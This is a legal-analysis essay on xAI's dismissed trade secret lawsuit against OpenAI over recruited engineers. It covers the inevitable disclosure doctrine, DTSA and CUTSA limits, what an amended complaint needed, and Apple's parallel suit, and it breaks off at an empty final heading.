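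A California appeal court rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, where a lock manufacturer sought an order stopping its former vice president of sales from doing similar work for a competitor. In one respect such an order is worse for the employee than a non-compete agreement, because he never agrees to it and has no chance to ask for more money in return.

Employers have kept trying to revive the inevitable disclosure theory under other names. In *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), a company's former vice president had taken a similar job at a competitor, but the company couldn't identify anything he had misappropriated. It hired a clinical psychologist, who testified that "from a neurological and physiological standpoint" the former vice president could not avoid using the company's information. IPWatchdog reports that the federal court excluded this testimony as irrelevant and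 recognised it as an inevitable disclosure argument.

OpenAI accused xAI of doing something similar. It asked Lin to strike the paragraphs about the five employees who had merely changed jobs, saying the "gist" of those paragraphs was that the employees would inevitably use xAI's information because they had once had access to it. OpenAI cited *UCAR Technology v. Yan Li* (2017), where a federal judge in California struck similar allegations about former employees who had started a company in the same field. The comparison seems fair for the five who left xAI, but less so for former xAI employees Li and Fraiture, whom xAI accused of copying files.

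### The same facts in another state

xAI might have got further in one of the many places where, as Tishler explains, courts accept the theory. In the 2017 Illinois case about the thumb drive, the judge relied on this kind of inference when he let the claim against the new employer continue.

Fraiture would have been xAI's best example, because his job was similar and he had allegedly copied code. The finance executive might have been a second, and his obscene reply might have carried more weight than it did with Lin. In *PepsiCo* the court held Redmond's lack of candour against him, because it suggested that he could not be trusted to protect the secrets.

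The inevitable disclosure theory wouldn't have helped xAI with every employee. Li had no job at OpenAI in which to disclose anything, and for the two who simply left, xAI would have had to show that their new work made disclosure hard to avoid. Even courts that accept the theory usually want more than a move to a competitor.

Winning on this theory might also have gained xAI less than it wanted. Courts that accept the theory usually delay the employee's new job or restrict his duties. The theory rests on a prediction of what he will do, which is poor evidence that OpenAI had already used xAI's code and owed xAI money.

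### What the DTSA says about blocking a job

The federal statute limits such orders wherever the case is heard. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3), a court can issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation, but the injunction cannot prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship. Any conditions the court puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the ...". So a judge could forbid an engineer to work on a particular project because he had copied files about it, but not merely because he remembered how his old employer did things.

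The injunction also can't conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to practise their trade, which in California is § 16600. An employer therefore can't avoid California's policy by suing under federal law.

None of this decided OpenAI's motion, because these limits apply to injunctions, not to liability. But they do raise a question about the temporary order barring Li from OpenAI, because the DTSA, read literally, forbids an order that keeps someone out of a job. The best defence of the order is that it imposed a condition Li could meet by getting rid of the files, and that it rested on evidence of what he had taken. If xAI had sought the same order because of what Li remembered, it should have lost.

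### The unfair competition claim

xAI's claim under the UCL gave it a second way to complain about the hiring. The statute is broad, but a private plaintiff can't recover damages under it, only an injunction or the return of money or property.

In its original complaint, xAI relied only on the part of the UCL that forbids *unlawful* practices. A company that breaks almost any statute in the course of business may also violate this part of the UCL. xAI based its UCL claim on OpenAI's alleged violation of the DTSA, so the claim merely restated its trade secret claim and couldn't cover any hiring that the DTSA didn't.

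By January 2026 xAI was also relying on the part of the law that forbids *unfair* practices. A practice can be unfair without breaking another law, so this part gave xAI a better basis for challenging the recruiting. Belanger quotes xAI's accusation that OpenAI was trying to "destroy legitimate competition in the AI industry" and forcing xAI "to unfairly compete against its own trade secrets." The difficulty is that in the second phrase xAI was complaining that a competitor had its secrets, which is what a trade secret claim is for.

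xAI argued that OpenAI's poaching had harmed competition as well. In the January notice from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin's tentative answer was that every allegation about this concerned "poaching in service of acquiring xAI's trade secrets". xAI had given no other reason why hiring these people was anticompetitive. Where the complaint explained what made OpenAI's conduct unfair, it mentioned only the misappropriation of confidential information.

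Hiring talented people in order to deny them to a competitor can also be illegal under American antitrust law, as the Ninth Circuit recognised in *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990). Antitrust lawyers call this predatory hiring. For example, a dominant company might hire a small competitor's best engineers and give them nothing to do, so that the competitor can't finish its product. But xAI alleged nearly the opposite. It said that OpenAI wanted these people for what they knew, and that it put at least one of them to work in the area he knew about.

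### Displacement by California's trade secret act

Lin's main tentative reason for rejecting the UCL claim was that CUTSA, California's trade secret statute, had displaced it. CUTSA provides the only civil remedy under state law for conduct it covers, apart from claims for breach of contract. Lin called this preemption, though lawyers also call it supersession.

The test is whether xAI's UCL claim could stand without the trade secret facts. Without the alleged theft, the claim was that OpenAI had recruited eight people from a competitor, offered two of them a lot of money and used a private messaging app to talk to them, all of which California allows.

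Oddly, xAI had never sued under CUTSA. But that didn't save the claim, because, as OpenAI argued, CUTSA displaces overlapping state claims even when the plaintiff doesn't use it. OpenAI cited *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* and *Tri Tool v. Hales* (2023), two federal decisions in California that applied the rule to plaintiffs who had made no CUTSA claim. (The DTSA claim was safe from this rule, since a state can't displace a federal statute.)

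CUTSA places restrictions on plaintiffs who sue under it. For example, the owner must identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can start discovery about them. If a plaintiff that chose federal law could leave CUTSA out of its complaint and call the same theft unfair competition, it would get a state-law remedy without accepting those restrictions.

xAI could not have avoided the problem by calling its work chats, for instance, merely confidential rather than trade secrets, either. OpenAI also cited *Albert's Organics v. Holzman* (2020), where a federal court in California held that CUTSA displaced a UCL claim based on the misappropriation of "trade secrets and confidential information".

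Lin's final reason for rejecting the claim in February seems to have been simpler. Daily Journal reports that she rejected it because it relied on the misappropriation allegations, which she had already found insufficient. Belanger also says the claim depended entirely on xAI's theory that OpenAI poached staff to steal secrets. Neither report mentions displacement.

If the UCL claim failed only because the trade secret claim did, better facts about misappropriation could have revived both. If CUTSA had displaced the UCL claim, those facts wouldn't have helped it, and xAI would have needed an objection to the hiring that didn't involve secrets. xAI didn't test either possibility. It left the UCL claim out of its next complaint, according to the June order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

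### The interference claim, and when recruiting is unlawful

The interference claim in xAI's original complaint came closest to challenging the recruiting itself. xAI alleged that OpenAI had intentionally interfered with its "prospective economic advantage", meaning the future benefit it expected from its business relationships. OpenAI replied that the only wrongful act alleged in the claim was "violating the DTSA", and that CUTSA therefore displaced this claim too.

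Lin never decided whether that was right, because xAI dropped the claim when it rewrote its complaint. xAI probably lost little, because the court in *Albert's Organics* had held that CUTSA displaced an interference claim whose only wrongful act was trade secret misappropriation.

The leading California case on recruiting is *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004). Two lawyers left an immigration firm without notice and persuaded some of its staff to join their new firm. They also destroyed the old firm's computer files, took confidential information and improperly solicited its clients. The California Supreme Court held that a company can sue over the loss of employees who were free to quit at any time, but only if the recruiter induced them to leave by doing something independently wrongful, which takes more than making a better offer. The court found that these lawyers had done so and upheld the judgment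 against them.

If xAI's engineers could quit at any time, as most American employees can, xAI could sue over the recruiting only by alleging a wrongful act besides the hiring itself. The only such act it named was the misappropriation of its secrets, which CUTSA reserves for trade secret law. It did not allege a different kind of wrong, such as a recruiter threatening its engineers or lying to them about xAI's finances.

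A hiring company can still be liable for stolen files, but that claim is about the files rather than the recruiting. In *Applied Medical Distribution v. Jarrells* (2024), an employee put files in a folder called "Good Stuff", copied it to a thumb drive, uploaded it to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. IPWatchdog reports that a jury found both him and the new employer liable for misappropriation, and that the appeal court upheld a permanent injunction even though the plaintiff hadn't proved any damages.

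Recruiting can also become part of a trade secret claim if the interviewer uses it to extract secrets. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, told Daily Journal that a company crosses the line when it seeks a competitor's secret materials or asks questions "calculated to elicit proprietary information rather than transferable expertise." Apple, for example, alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, used internal Apple information to question job candidates about confidential projects. In the complaint that Lin dismissed in February, xAI didn't describe any question that anyone at OpenAI had asked Li or Fraiture.

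## What would an amended complaint have needed to add?

xAI needed at least one specific fact connecting OpenAI to its trade secrets. Judge Lin had rejected three theories of liability in February, and each lacked something different, but xAI only had to repair one of them. Belanger quotes her as finding no "nonconclusory allegations that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed, or used xAI's trade secrets".

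### The missing facts

| Theory | What xAI had alleged | What was missing | A hypothetical fact that might have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Two engineers copied source code while the same recruiter was in touch with them | A request for the material, or a job that depended on delivering it | A message in which the recruiter asked an engineer to bring the code |
| Knowing acquisition | Li gave a presentation containing xAI's secrets | Which secret OpenAI received, and a warning sign that it was receiving it wrongfully | A slide of unreleased source code marked "xAI confidential", shown to a named manager |
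| Vicarious liability | Fraiture copied source code and then took a similar job | Work done at OpenAI with the material | A record of Fraiture opening the code in September 2025 to finish a task for OpenAI |

Any of these facts would probably have got xAI to discovery, provided it described the trade secret well enough. Several of its allegations, including the one about the work chats, were also weak on that point.

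In March 2026 Tishler suggested much the same additions for inducement. She also thought xAI could look for signs of its information in OpenAI's products or internal systems. Such signs would be especially useful because xAI wouldn't need to know which engineer had used the code or what his manager knew. If the code was in the product, somebody at OpenAI had very likely put it there as part of the job.

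A ninth departure, a higher salary or another unexplained Signal message would have added little, because each would be as consistent with an innocent explanation as the facts Lin had already found insufficient.

### A weak allegation, rewritten

xAI had alleged that OpenAI "directed, instructed, financially rewarded, and/or otherwise encouraged" the thefts. A much better version might look like this:

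> This is a hypothetical allegation. On 21 July 2025 the recruiter told Li over Signal that OpenAI would make him an offer once he could show the team xAI's training code itself, because his slides had not been enough. On 25 July Li copied the source code to his personal cloud account and wrote to her that he had all of it. She replied "nw!" Three days later OpenAI sent him the offer.

The request and Li's message about having the code are invented. xAI alleged neither, and OpenAI says the recruiter knew nothing about any download. The upload and the two-letter reply come from xAI's allegations, and the date of the offer comes from OpenAI.

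The first sentence adds most of what the complaint needed. It identifies who asked, when, and for what, and alleges that the job depended on the answer. It also implies that OpenAI knew the code was xAI's, since a recruiter who asks an xAI engineer for xAI's unreleased code knows whose it is.

A careful lawyer would also allege that Li then sent or showed the code to someone at OpenAI. Lin never had to decide whether encouraging a theft is enough when the company receives nothing.

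The rewritten version would be much weaker if the recruiter had only told Li to bring examples of his best work. xAI would then need another fact to show that she meant the code, such as an earlier conversation about it or her complaining that his published work was no use to her.

xAI wouldn't necessarily have needed the exact message. In *Tarantino*, the judge inferred an instruction from the long working relationship between two brokers and from what each did with the same client. xAI could have tried something similar if, say, another candidate had told it that the same recruiter asked him for code too.

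### How plaintiffs have shown use from the outside

A plaintiff with no such message can try to show that the competitor used its secrets. It can sometimes do this without the competitor's internal documents, because a stolen design may be visible in the product. Lin had accepted this kind of inference in *Flexport*, and Beck Reed Riden describes several other federal cases in California where plaintiffs succeeded this way.

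In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk, which makes design software, accused a competitor of building its program from stolen Autodesk code. The two products had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs", which Autodesk said could only have come from copying large parts of its code. Shared bugs are much better evidence of copying than shared features, because competitors may add the same features to satisfy customers but are unlikely to make the same obscure error independently. The court refused to dismiss the trade secret claims.

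In *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021), the court also let a claim continue where the sign of use was the defendant's sudden ability to make a competing product. The defendant had no experience in the industry before it allegedly obtained the plaintiff's secrets, and then it released the product. The same court had let a similar claim continue in *Yeiser Research & Development v. Teknor Apex* (2017), where the defendant received confidential designs for a compact garden hose, a product it had not previously been able to make, and then released one.

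Patents can also be evidence that a company used stolen secrets, because an applicant has to describe its invention in a document that eventually becomes public. *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022) depended partly on an allegation that the defendant had filed patents on technology similar to the plaintiff's secrets. This evidence is less direct than a copied bug, because a competitor working on the same problem might reach the same solution by itself. The plaintiff therefore also has to show that the filings came after the alleged theft and resemble what was taken.

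*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) is the closest of these cases to artificial intelligence. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, alleged that its former chief executive and its head of hardware technology had taken its source code to a new competitor, AllRide. WeRide couldn't compare the two companies' code, so it relied on timing. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the former employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert thought nobody could have developed them independently in that time.

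Another clue was that AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs on the front bumper or the rear-view mirror. WeRide's expert explained that WeRide's source code would only be useful with the radar in that position.

The judge in *WeRide* was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to produce evidence that it is likely to win, which is harder than writing a plausible complaint. So xAI wouldn't have needed an expert to say that OpenAI's progress was impossible. But if xAI could have alleged anything like the ten weeks or the radar, *WeRide* would have been a strong case to cite.

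### Why a language model hides the signs

xAI would have had trouble using any of these methods against a language model.

Someone who buys a design program runs that program, so a copied bug may appear on the screen. A ChatGPT user sees text from a model that OpenAI has already trained, and a mistake in the training code would rarely leave a recognisable trace in that text. (Stolen training data might be easier to spot, since models sometimes repeat passages they have learned. But what xAI accused the two engineers of copying was mainly source code.)

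A sudden new ability is hard to find in a company that, unlike Diomics, was already a leader in its field. Beck Reed Riden adds that AI companies release new abilities so often that it's hard to tell whether a new one came from theft or from research.

Any OpenAI patent application would have been published too late for xAI to use. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing. If OpenAI had filed one on the day Fraiture started, 2 September 2025, it would not normally have become public until March 2027, a year after xAI's deadline for an amended complaint.

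xAI's data centre methods might have been easier to check than its code. A data centre is a large building that needs permits and a great deal of electricity, and xAI claimed that its advantage lay in launching one quickly. If OpenAI had suddenly started completing its data centres in a fraction of its previous time, using an unusual sequence of steps that xAI kept secret, xAI could have alleged that. It would still have had to deal with OpenAI's contractors and partners, who might have sped things up for their own reasons.

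Beck Reed Riden connects the difficulty to the fact that even the builders of language models don't fully understand them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in May 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." He meant that OpenAI couldn't trace a model's output back to the decisions behind it.

Source code consists of written instructions that people can read. If xAI's code had reached OpenAI, it would probably be in OpenAI's code repositories, where an expert could compare the files and see who added them and when. But xAI couldn't check those repositories because only OpenAI had access to them.

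If an OpenAI engineer knowingly worked from xAI's code, he used it, even if the finished model turned out no better. Even a full search might not reveal how much the stolen code had improved the model, but this matters mainly for how much money xAI could recover.

### Apple's complaint

On 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin finally dismissed xAI's case, Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district over secrets about Apple's devices. It also sued io Products, the hardware company OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees who now worked at OpenAI: Tang Tan, its chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer. OpenAI denies the allegations.

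In Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), the company attributed these acts to OpenAI and its executives, among others:

- Tan told job candidates who still worked for Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". The parts included batteries and circuit boards.
- OpenAI asked candidates to bring design files and prototypes, and to prepare slides on matters such as how they chose components and suppliers.
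- Tan used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products. One candidate took screenshots of files about a secret project hours before an interview in which Tan asked about it.
- OpenAI, by itself or through io, got one of Apple's partners to carry out a secret metal-finishing process for it, and misled the partner into believing that Apple had agreed.
- OpenAI approached another Apple supplier with questions that only an Apple insider would have known to ask.
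- Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", about the security checks that Apple carries out when people leave.

Apple also alleged that Liu kept an Apple laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026. According to Apple, he discovered in February that a bug still let him into its network storage, and he called this "so funny" in a message to a colleague still at Apple. Apple said he then downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI.

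Set against the facts that xAI was missing, the difference is large:

| Missing from xAI's case | What xAI alleged instead | What Apple alleged |
|---|---|---|
| A request for secret material | A recruiter's link, and a reply to an unknown message | Requests by an executive and other interviewers for parts, design files and prototypes |
| Receipt, with a warning sign | One presentation to unnamed people, with no description of the contents | Interviews run by former Apple staff who knew Apple's code names and its secrecy rules |
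| Misuse while working for OpenAI | One failed attempt to open a document | Dozens of files downloaded by a current OpenAI engineer |
| Use for OpenAI's benefit | None that Lin could identify | A secret metal-finishing process carried out for OpenAI |

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* describes the two cases as depending on "almost identical questions". That is true of the law, since both companies sued under the DTSA over conduct surrounding OpenAI's hiring. But Apple, unlike xAI, was able to allege what people at OpenAI had done.

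If Apple can support its metal-finishing allegation, OpenAI benefited from a secret process it got from a partner it had deceived, and the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. That allegation doesn't depend on what OpenAI's recruits kept on their laptops. The interviews are also easy to attribute to OpenAI, because choosing people for the hardware division is part of the chief hardware officer's job.

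Tan's seniority also helps to show knowledge. He worked at Apple for 24 years and had himself promised to protect its secrets, so he could hardly claim not to know that its engineers owed it a duty of secrecy. Nobody knows who watched Li's alleged presentation, so xAI could not show in a similar way what that person would have recognised.

Apple's complaint also has weaknesses. A candidate who brings the battery of an iPhone that has been on sale for two years may reveal nothing, because anyone can buy the phone and take it apart. Apple gave examples of unreleased projects, but it didn't allege that every part on its list was still secret. Asking candidates to present past work is also normal, and Lin had just treated questions about past projects as "routine" when she dismissed xAI's case in June, Bloomberg Government reports.

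Parts of Apple's complaint were as vague as xAI's. Apple alleged that departing employees sent its confidential information to their personal email accounts at "OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". An employee acting for OpenAI's benefit may have done so on his own initiative, so the allegation leaves open whether OpenAI itself did anything wrong, which is the question on which xAI's complaint failed. If Apple had alleged nothing more, its complaint would have had a similar problem.

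### OpenAI's answers to Apple

OpenAI has argued that Apple wants to stop people leaving for a competitor and is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). On its website, OpenAI says that Apple employees contacted Liu after he had left and asked him to help them find the information he is accused of accessing. It blames Apple for not closing former employees' accounts, and says Tan has always told his team that they don't want Apple's secrets.

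The explanation about Liu could matter a lot. If he opened the files because his former colleagues needed help, he may not have broken any rule Apple cared about at the time, and he wasn't doing it for OpenAI. But that explanation is less plausible for dozens of downloads than for one or two.

OpenAI also moved to dismiss Apple's complaint, arguing that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible" as Apple's (MacRumors, 2026). Apple replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent a case goes forward when two plausible explanations compete. The same disagreement ran through xAI's case, where Lin chose the stricter rule and asked for facts tending to rule out the innocent explanation. Apple has a better chance than xAI of satisfying either rule, because there are fewer innocent reasons to ask a competitor's engineer for a prototype than there are for a recruiter to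 send a link.

Apple also argued that it shouldn't have to describe its secrets in detail yet. According to Cult of Mac, Apple cited a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling and said that a detailed description in a public complaint would reveal the secrets it wanted to protect.

### What the court has done in Apple's case

Judge Edward Davila, who decided *Apple v. Rivos* and *Autodesk*, is also hearing Apple's case. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in mid-October 2026. The rulings reported up to then mostly favored Apple, but they don't settle whether its complaint is sufficient.

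In August, Apple asked Davila for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from soliciting Apple's confidential information or using what it had allegedly already obtained, according to Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). Apple also said that month that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

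On 13 October Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over some evidence early. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), they had 14 days to produce the guides, checklists and scripts that OpenAI used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group, and five days to produce anything they had already collected for the case, such as copies of devices' contents. Apple could also question Liu, Tan and a third person under oath.

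Davila refused to give Apple all of OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries at this stage. He thought the defendants' fear that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous". But he noted that Apple had already given them a preliminary list of its trade secrets, which made the search less open-ended.

According to the same order, Apple's computer expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026, while working for OpenAI. The defendants' computer expert reported no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, which leaves open whether he used one in some other way. Davila left the competing findings about deleted evidence for later.

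At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal. He was less receptive to an inspection of every device and repository that might contain Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among its 400 or so former Apple employees, and that the inspections could be limited to a small number of people. This was a sensible concession, because it avoided resting Apple's case on how many people OpenAI had hired.

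If Davila finds that Apple is likely to win against OpenAI, he can hardly dismiss the same claim as implausible. But a judge's remark at a hearing isn't a ruling, and the injunction may change little for OpenAI. Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI voluntarily promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants had also agreed to a forensic inspection by 23 October.

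AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that Davila granted Apple more discovery later that month, covering OpenAI's recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools. AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the companies were still accusing each other at the end of November, when Apple filed a more detailed account of how and when it believes the thefts happened.

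Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made its own accusation to Davila, alleging that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple sent over a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple answered that it has policies against using other companies' information and had found no evidence for the claim. OpenAI had said something similar about its own policies when xAI sued it.

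### The evidence on the other side

Apple knew far more than xAI did, but it also complained of having "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI. Any company in this position can raise the serious objection that it must describe a secret conversation before it is allowed to see the messages. If an OpenAI recruiter had asked Li for the code in a phone call, and Li refused to talk about it, xAI might never have been able to write a sufficient complaint, even though its claim would have been true.

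Courts can let a plaintiff gather evidence before they rule on a motion to dismiss. Davila gave Apple early discovery while OpenAI's motion was pending. Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* reports that Lin said she was leaning towards pausing discovery in xAI's case until OpenAI's motion to dismiss that case was heard. The two judges' approaches are closer than they appear, because Apple had already alleged specific acts. Davila could order OpenAI to produce its interview guides because Apple had alleged what interviewers were asking for.

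One reply to the objection is that a company should start by suing the people who took the files. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of them. Their devices and testimony might have led xAI to any messages from OpenAI.

This doesn't always work. Li, for instance, invoked the Fifth Amendment, and employment contracts can also prevent it. Apple noted that Liu's contract requires arbitration except for requests for preliminary court orders. Apple could bring him into the same case as OpenAI only because of that exception.

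Another reply is that a company can investigate a great deal before it sues. Apple found much of its evidence on its own equipment, without needing OpenAI's cooperation. According to its complaint, messages about the interviews, including Tan's instructions to bring parts, were still on laptops Apple had issued to its staff, and Apple's server logs recorded the downloads from its network.

xAI examined its own equipment as well, which is presumably how it could describe Li renaming and compressing files. It found no comparable messages from OpenAI. There may have been none to find. But if OpenAI is right that xAI has its staff use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, xAI had also given up one of the best places to look.

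xAI also had its remaining engineers to ask. OpenAI was recruiting widely, so some of them had probably spoken to its recruiters and turned them down. If OpenAI was asking candidates for code, one of those engineers might have been willing to say so, and xAI wouldn't have needed a court order to get a statement from a current employee. Beck Reed Riden recommends having experts study the competitor's public products, papers and patents before filing. It also recommends sending an early demand that the competitor preserve its records, since a guilty company would most want to destroy its internal development history.

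A letter can put the recipient on notice as well as preserve evidence. Apple said it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to raise its concerns and ask what precautions OpenAI was taking, but never got an answer. If that's right, OpenAI can't easily claim that it had no reason for suspicion afterwards. In xAI's dispute, by contrast, OpenAI says its own lawyers asked xAI what was missing and xAI didn't reply.

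These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a company that makes its requests by phone and hires only discreet people may still escape a claim it deserves to face. But they do show that a plaintiff has more to work with before discovery than xAI's complaint suggests.

### The six-month pause

After the February ruling, xAI asked Lin to pause the case for six months so it could look for facts to strengthen its claims. OpenAI objected, calling the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

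Lin refused on 9 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law, she reasoned that xAI should have sufficiently investigated the facts before suing.

Her reason follows from the federal rule that a lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry into the facts before signing a complaint. The same rule lets a plaintiff allege something it can't yet support, as long as it says so and will likely find the support later. xAI could rely on that for a detail, such as where the recruiter's link led, but much less easily for its central accusation that OpenAI was behind the thefts.

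xAI wasn't running out of time when it sued OpenAI, either. The DTSA gives an owner three years to sue after it discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it. xAI sued OpenAI only four weeks after it sued Li, although it already had a court order against him that dealt with the most urgent danger, the files he had allegedly taken. It could have spent another year following the evidence from Li and still had time to sue OpenAI.

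A company that believes a competitor is using its source code has an understandable reason to hurry, because every month of use may do more damage. Six months is not long in a case like this, especially with a criminal investigation making the most important devices unavailable. If the pause had not burdened OpenAI, Lin might have been wise to allow it.

But the accusation of theft against OpenAI would have stayed open for another six months after a judge had found no facts to support it, and the former employees xAI wanted to investigate would have spent that time under suspicion. xAI had also been free to seek evidence from third parties in the Li case since September 2025, so it had already had roughly the six months it was now asking for.

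The deadline stayed at 17 March. xAI had eight days left to write a better complaint from what it already knew.

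## What did xAI add in March 2026, and why did it fail again in June?

In March 2026 xAI added a new account of how OpenAI recruited Xuechen Li. It alleged that OpenAI's own models were falling behind, that OpenAI wanted the methods behind Grok 4, and that it tried to get them by asking Li about his work. Lin dismissed this complaint on 15 June, this time permanently. She found that asking candidates about their past work is an ordinary part of hiring, and that xAI had no facts showing that anyone at OpenAI knew Li was revealing a secret. Four weeks later xAI appealed, and on the same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

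### A case about one engineer

The complaint that Lin rejected in February covered eight employees. xAI then narrowed its allegations to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* (2026). But when OpenAI moved to dismiss the new complaint on 31 March, it said the new text "focused on Xuechen Li and the finance executive, and not on OpenAI's conduct", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026). So xAI had evidently added something about the executive too, though the ruling centred on Li.

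xAI probably chose him because his presentation was the only alleged instance of its secrets reaching OpenAI. Lin had also faulted xAI in February for alleging nothing about what OpenAI understood when it heard the presentation.

But Li never worked at OpenAI, so nothing he did could make OpenAI vicariously liable. By xAI's original dates, the presentation also came before the alleged upload of the source code, so the upload, xAI's most striking allegation, could show little about what Li had disclosed in the interview.

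The new complaint also alleged a motive for OpenAI. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, four days before the date it gave for the presentation. According to the Reuters report *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Claims Journal, 2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. It also alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood. Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is trained to favor those that score well, is one of the main ways to teach it to reason.

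If this is true, OpenAI had a reason to want xAI's methods, but it had just as much reason to want to hire Li. A company that is behind in a technique will naturally try to hire people who are good at it, and California law allows this.

xAI had also found some slides. heise online's *AI secrets* describes a presentation by Li with the words "confidential material" on the first slide, and reports that an xAI employee believed other slides contained trade secrets. That was more than xAI had offered before, when it hadn't described what Li presented.

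### The questions about past work

Lin thought that xAI was trying to make "routine" parts of hiring look sinister, such as asking Li about past projects and working out where he would fit best, Bloomberg Government reports. She wrote that xAI was treating a question about someone's earlier jobs as though it were encouragement to "divulge trade secrets", according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). "Without more", she continued, the question didn't make it plausible that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential. (Some reports call Li a new hire. He was still a candidate when he gave the presentation, and he never started the job.)

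The words "without more" matter because a question that is innocent in one interview may not be in another. Suppose an interviewer asks an engineer how he trained his last model, and he replies that he isn't allowed to go into details. She does nothing wrong if she moves on, but if she tells him that the offer depends on the details, she is asking him to break his promise of secrecy. xAI would have had a much stronger claim if it could have described that kind of pressure.

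Lin also worried that a ruling for xAI could make other companies liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work." This seems right, because almost every interview for a skilled job includes such a question, and almost every engineer at an AI company knows something secret. If those two facts were enough for liability, a company could sue over nearly any interview that one of its engineers had with a competitor.

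The alleged motive makes little difference here. It would make an ambiguous request look worse, for example if a recruiter had asked Li to "bring everything on Grok 4". But xAI alleged only an ordinary question from a company with a reason to be interested in the answer.

### What OpenAI's engineers could have known

Even if OpenAI hadn't induced Li to reveal anything, it might have been liable for knowingly acquiring a secret that he revealed on his own. To show this, xAI needed facts about what his listeners knew or had reason to know, and it relied on the slides for them.

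xAI had the slides and alleged that Li gave a presentation, but according to heise online, it didn't allege that he had used the slides when he applied to OpenAI. This omission is surprising, since xAI alleged other things on information and belief, including where the recruiter's link led. Its lawyers may have had too little basis for believing that OpenAI saw these slides.

Lin found that even if Li had shown them, the words "confidential material" wouldn't have given OpenAI reason to know that trade secrets were coming. The words might have referred to the non-disclosure agreement that Li signed while applying to OpenAI, or to internal xAI information that was sensitive but not a trade secret.

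The explanation about the non-disclosure agreement is somewhat generous to OpenAI. Companies usually ask candidates to sign these agreements to protect what the candidates learn about the company. Some agreements protect both sides, but a candidate who writes "confidential" on slides about his own work could easily mean that the work is confidential. In *Genentech*, where a label did help the plaintiff, the document also had the plaintiff's name on it, so the reader could see whose secret it was.

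Lin's point about sensitive information is harder to answer, because companies mark all sorts of documents confidential. The label was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had reason to know it was hearing a trade secret. It was better evidence that OpenAI had reason to know Li was breaking a duty of secrecy, because a candidate can also break that duty by revealing confidential information that isn't a trade secret. Lin used the stricter test, which required reason to know of a trade secret, but the statute's wording gives xAI a respectable argument that reason to know of the breach is enough.

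That argument wouldn't have saved the complaint, though, because xAI also had to identify a real trade secret, and Lin found its description of the slides too vague. Beck Reed Riden notes that a growing number of courts require plaintiffs to identify their secrets with "sufficient particularity". It also cites two law professors, Camilla Hrdy and John Villasenor, who think the AI industry tends to claim too much as secret.

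Reinforcement learning shows the difficulty. Researchers have published a great deal about it, and xAI itself announced when it released Grok 4 that it had used far more of it than for the previous model. Li's slides could have said only that xAI rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems, which would reveal no secret, or they could have included the exact mix of problems and the settings that worked best, which might be worth a lot of money. The judge couldn't tell which from an employee's opinion that the presentation contained secrets.

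### Is passive receipt enough?

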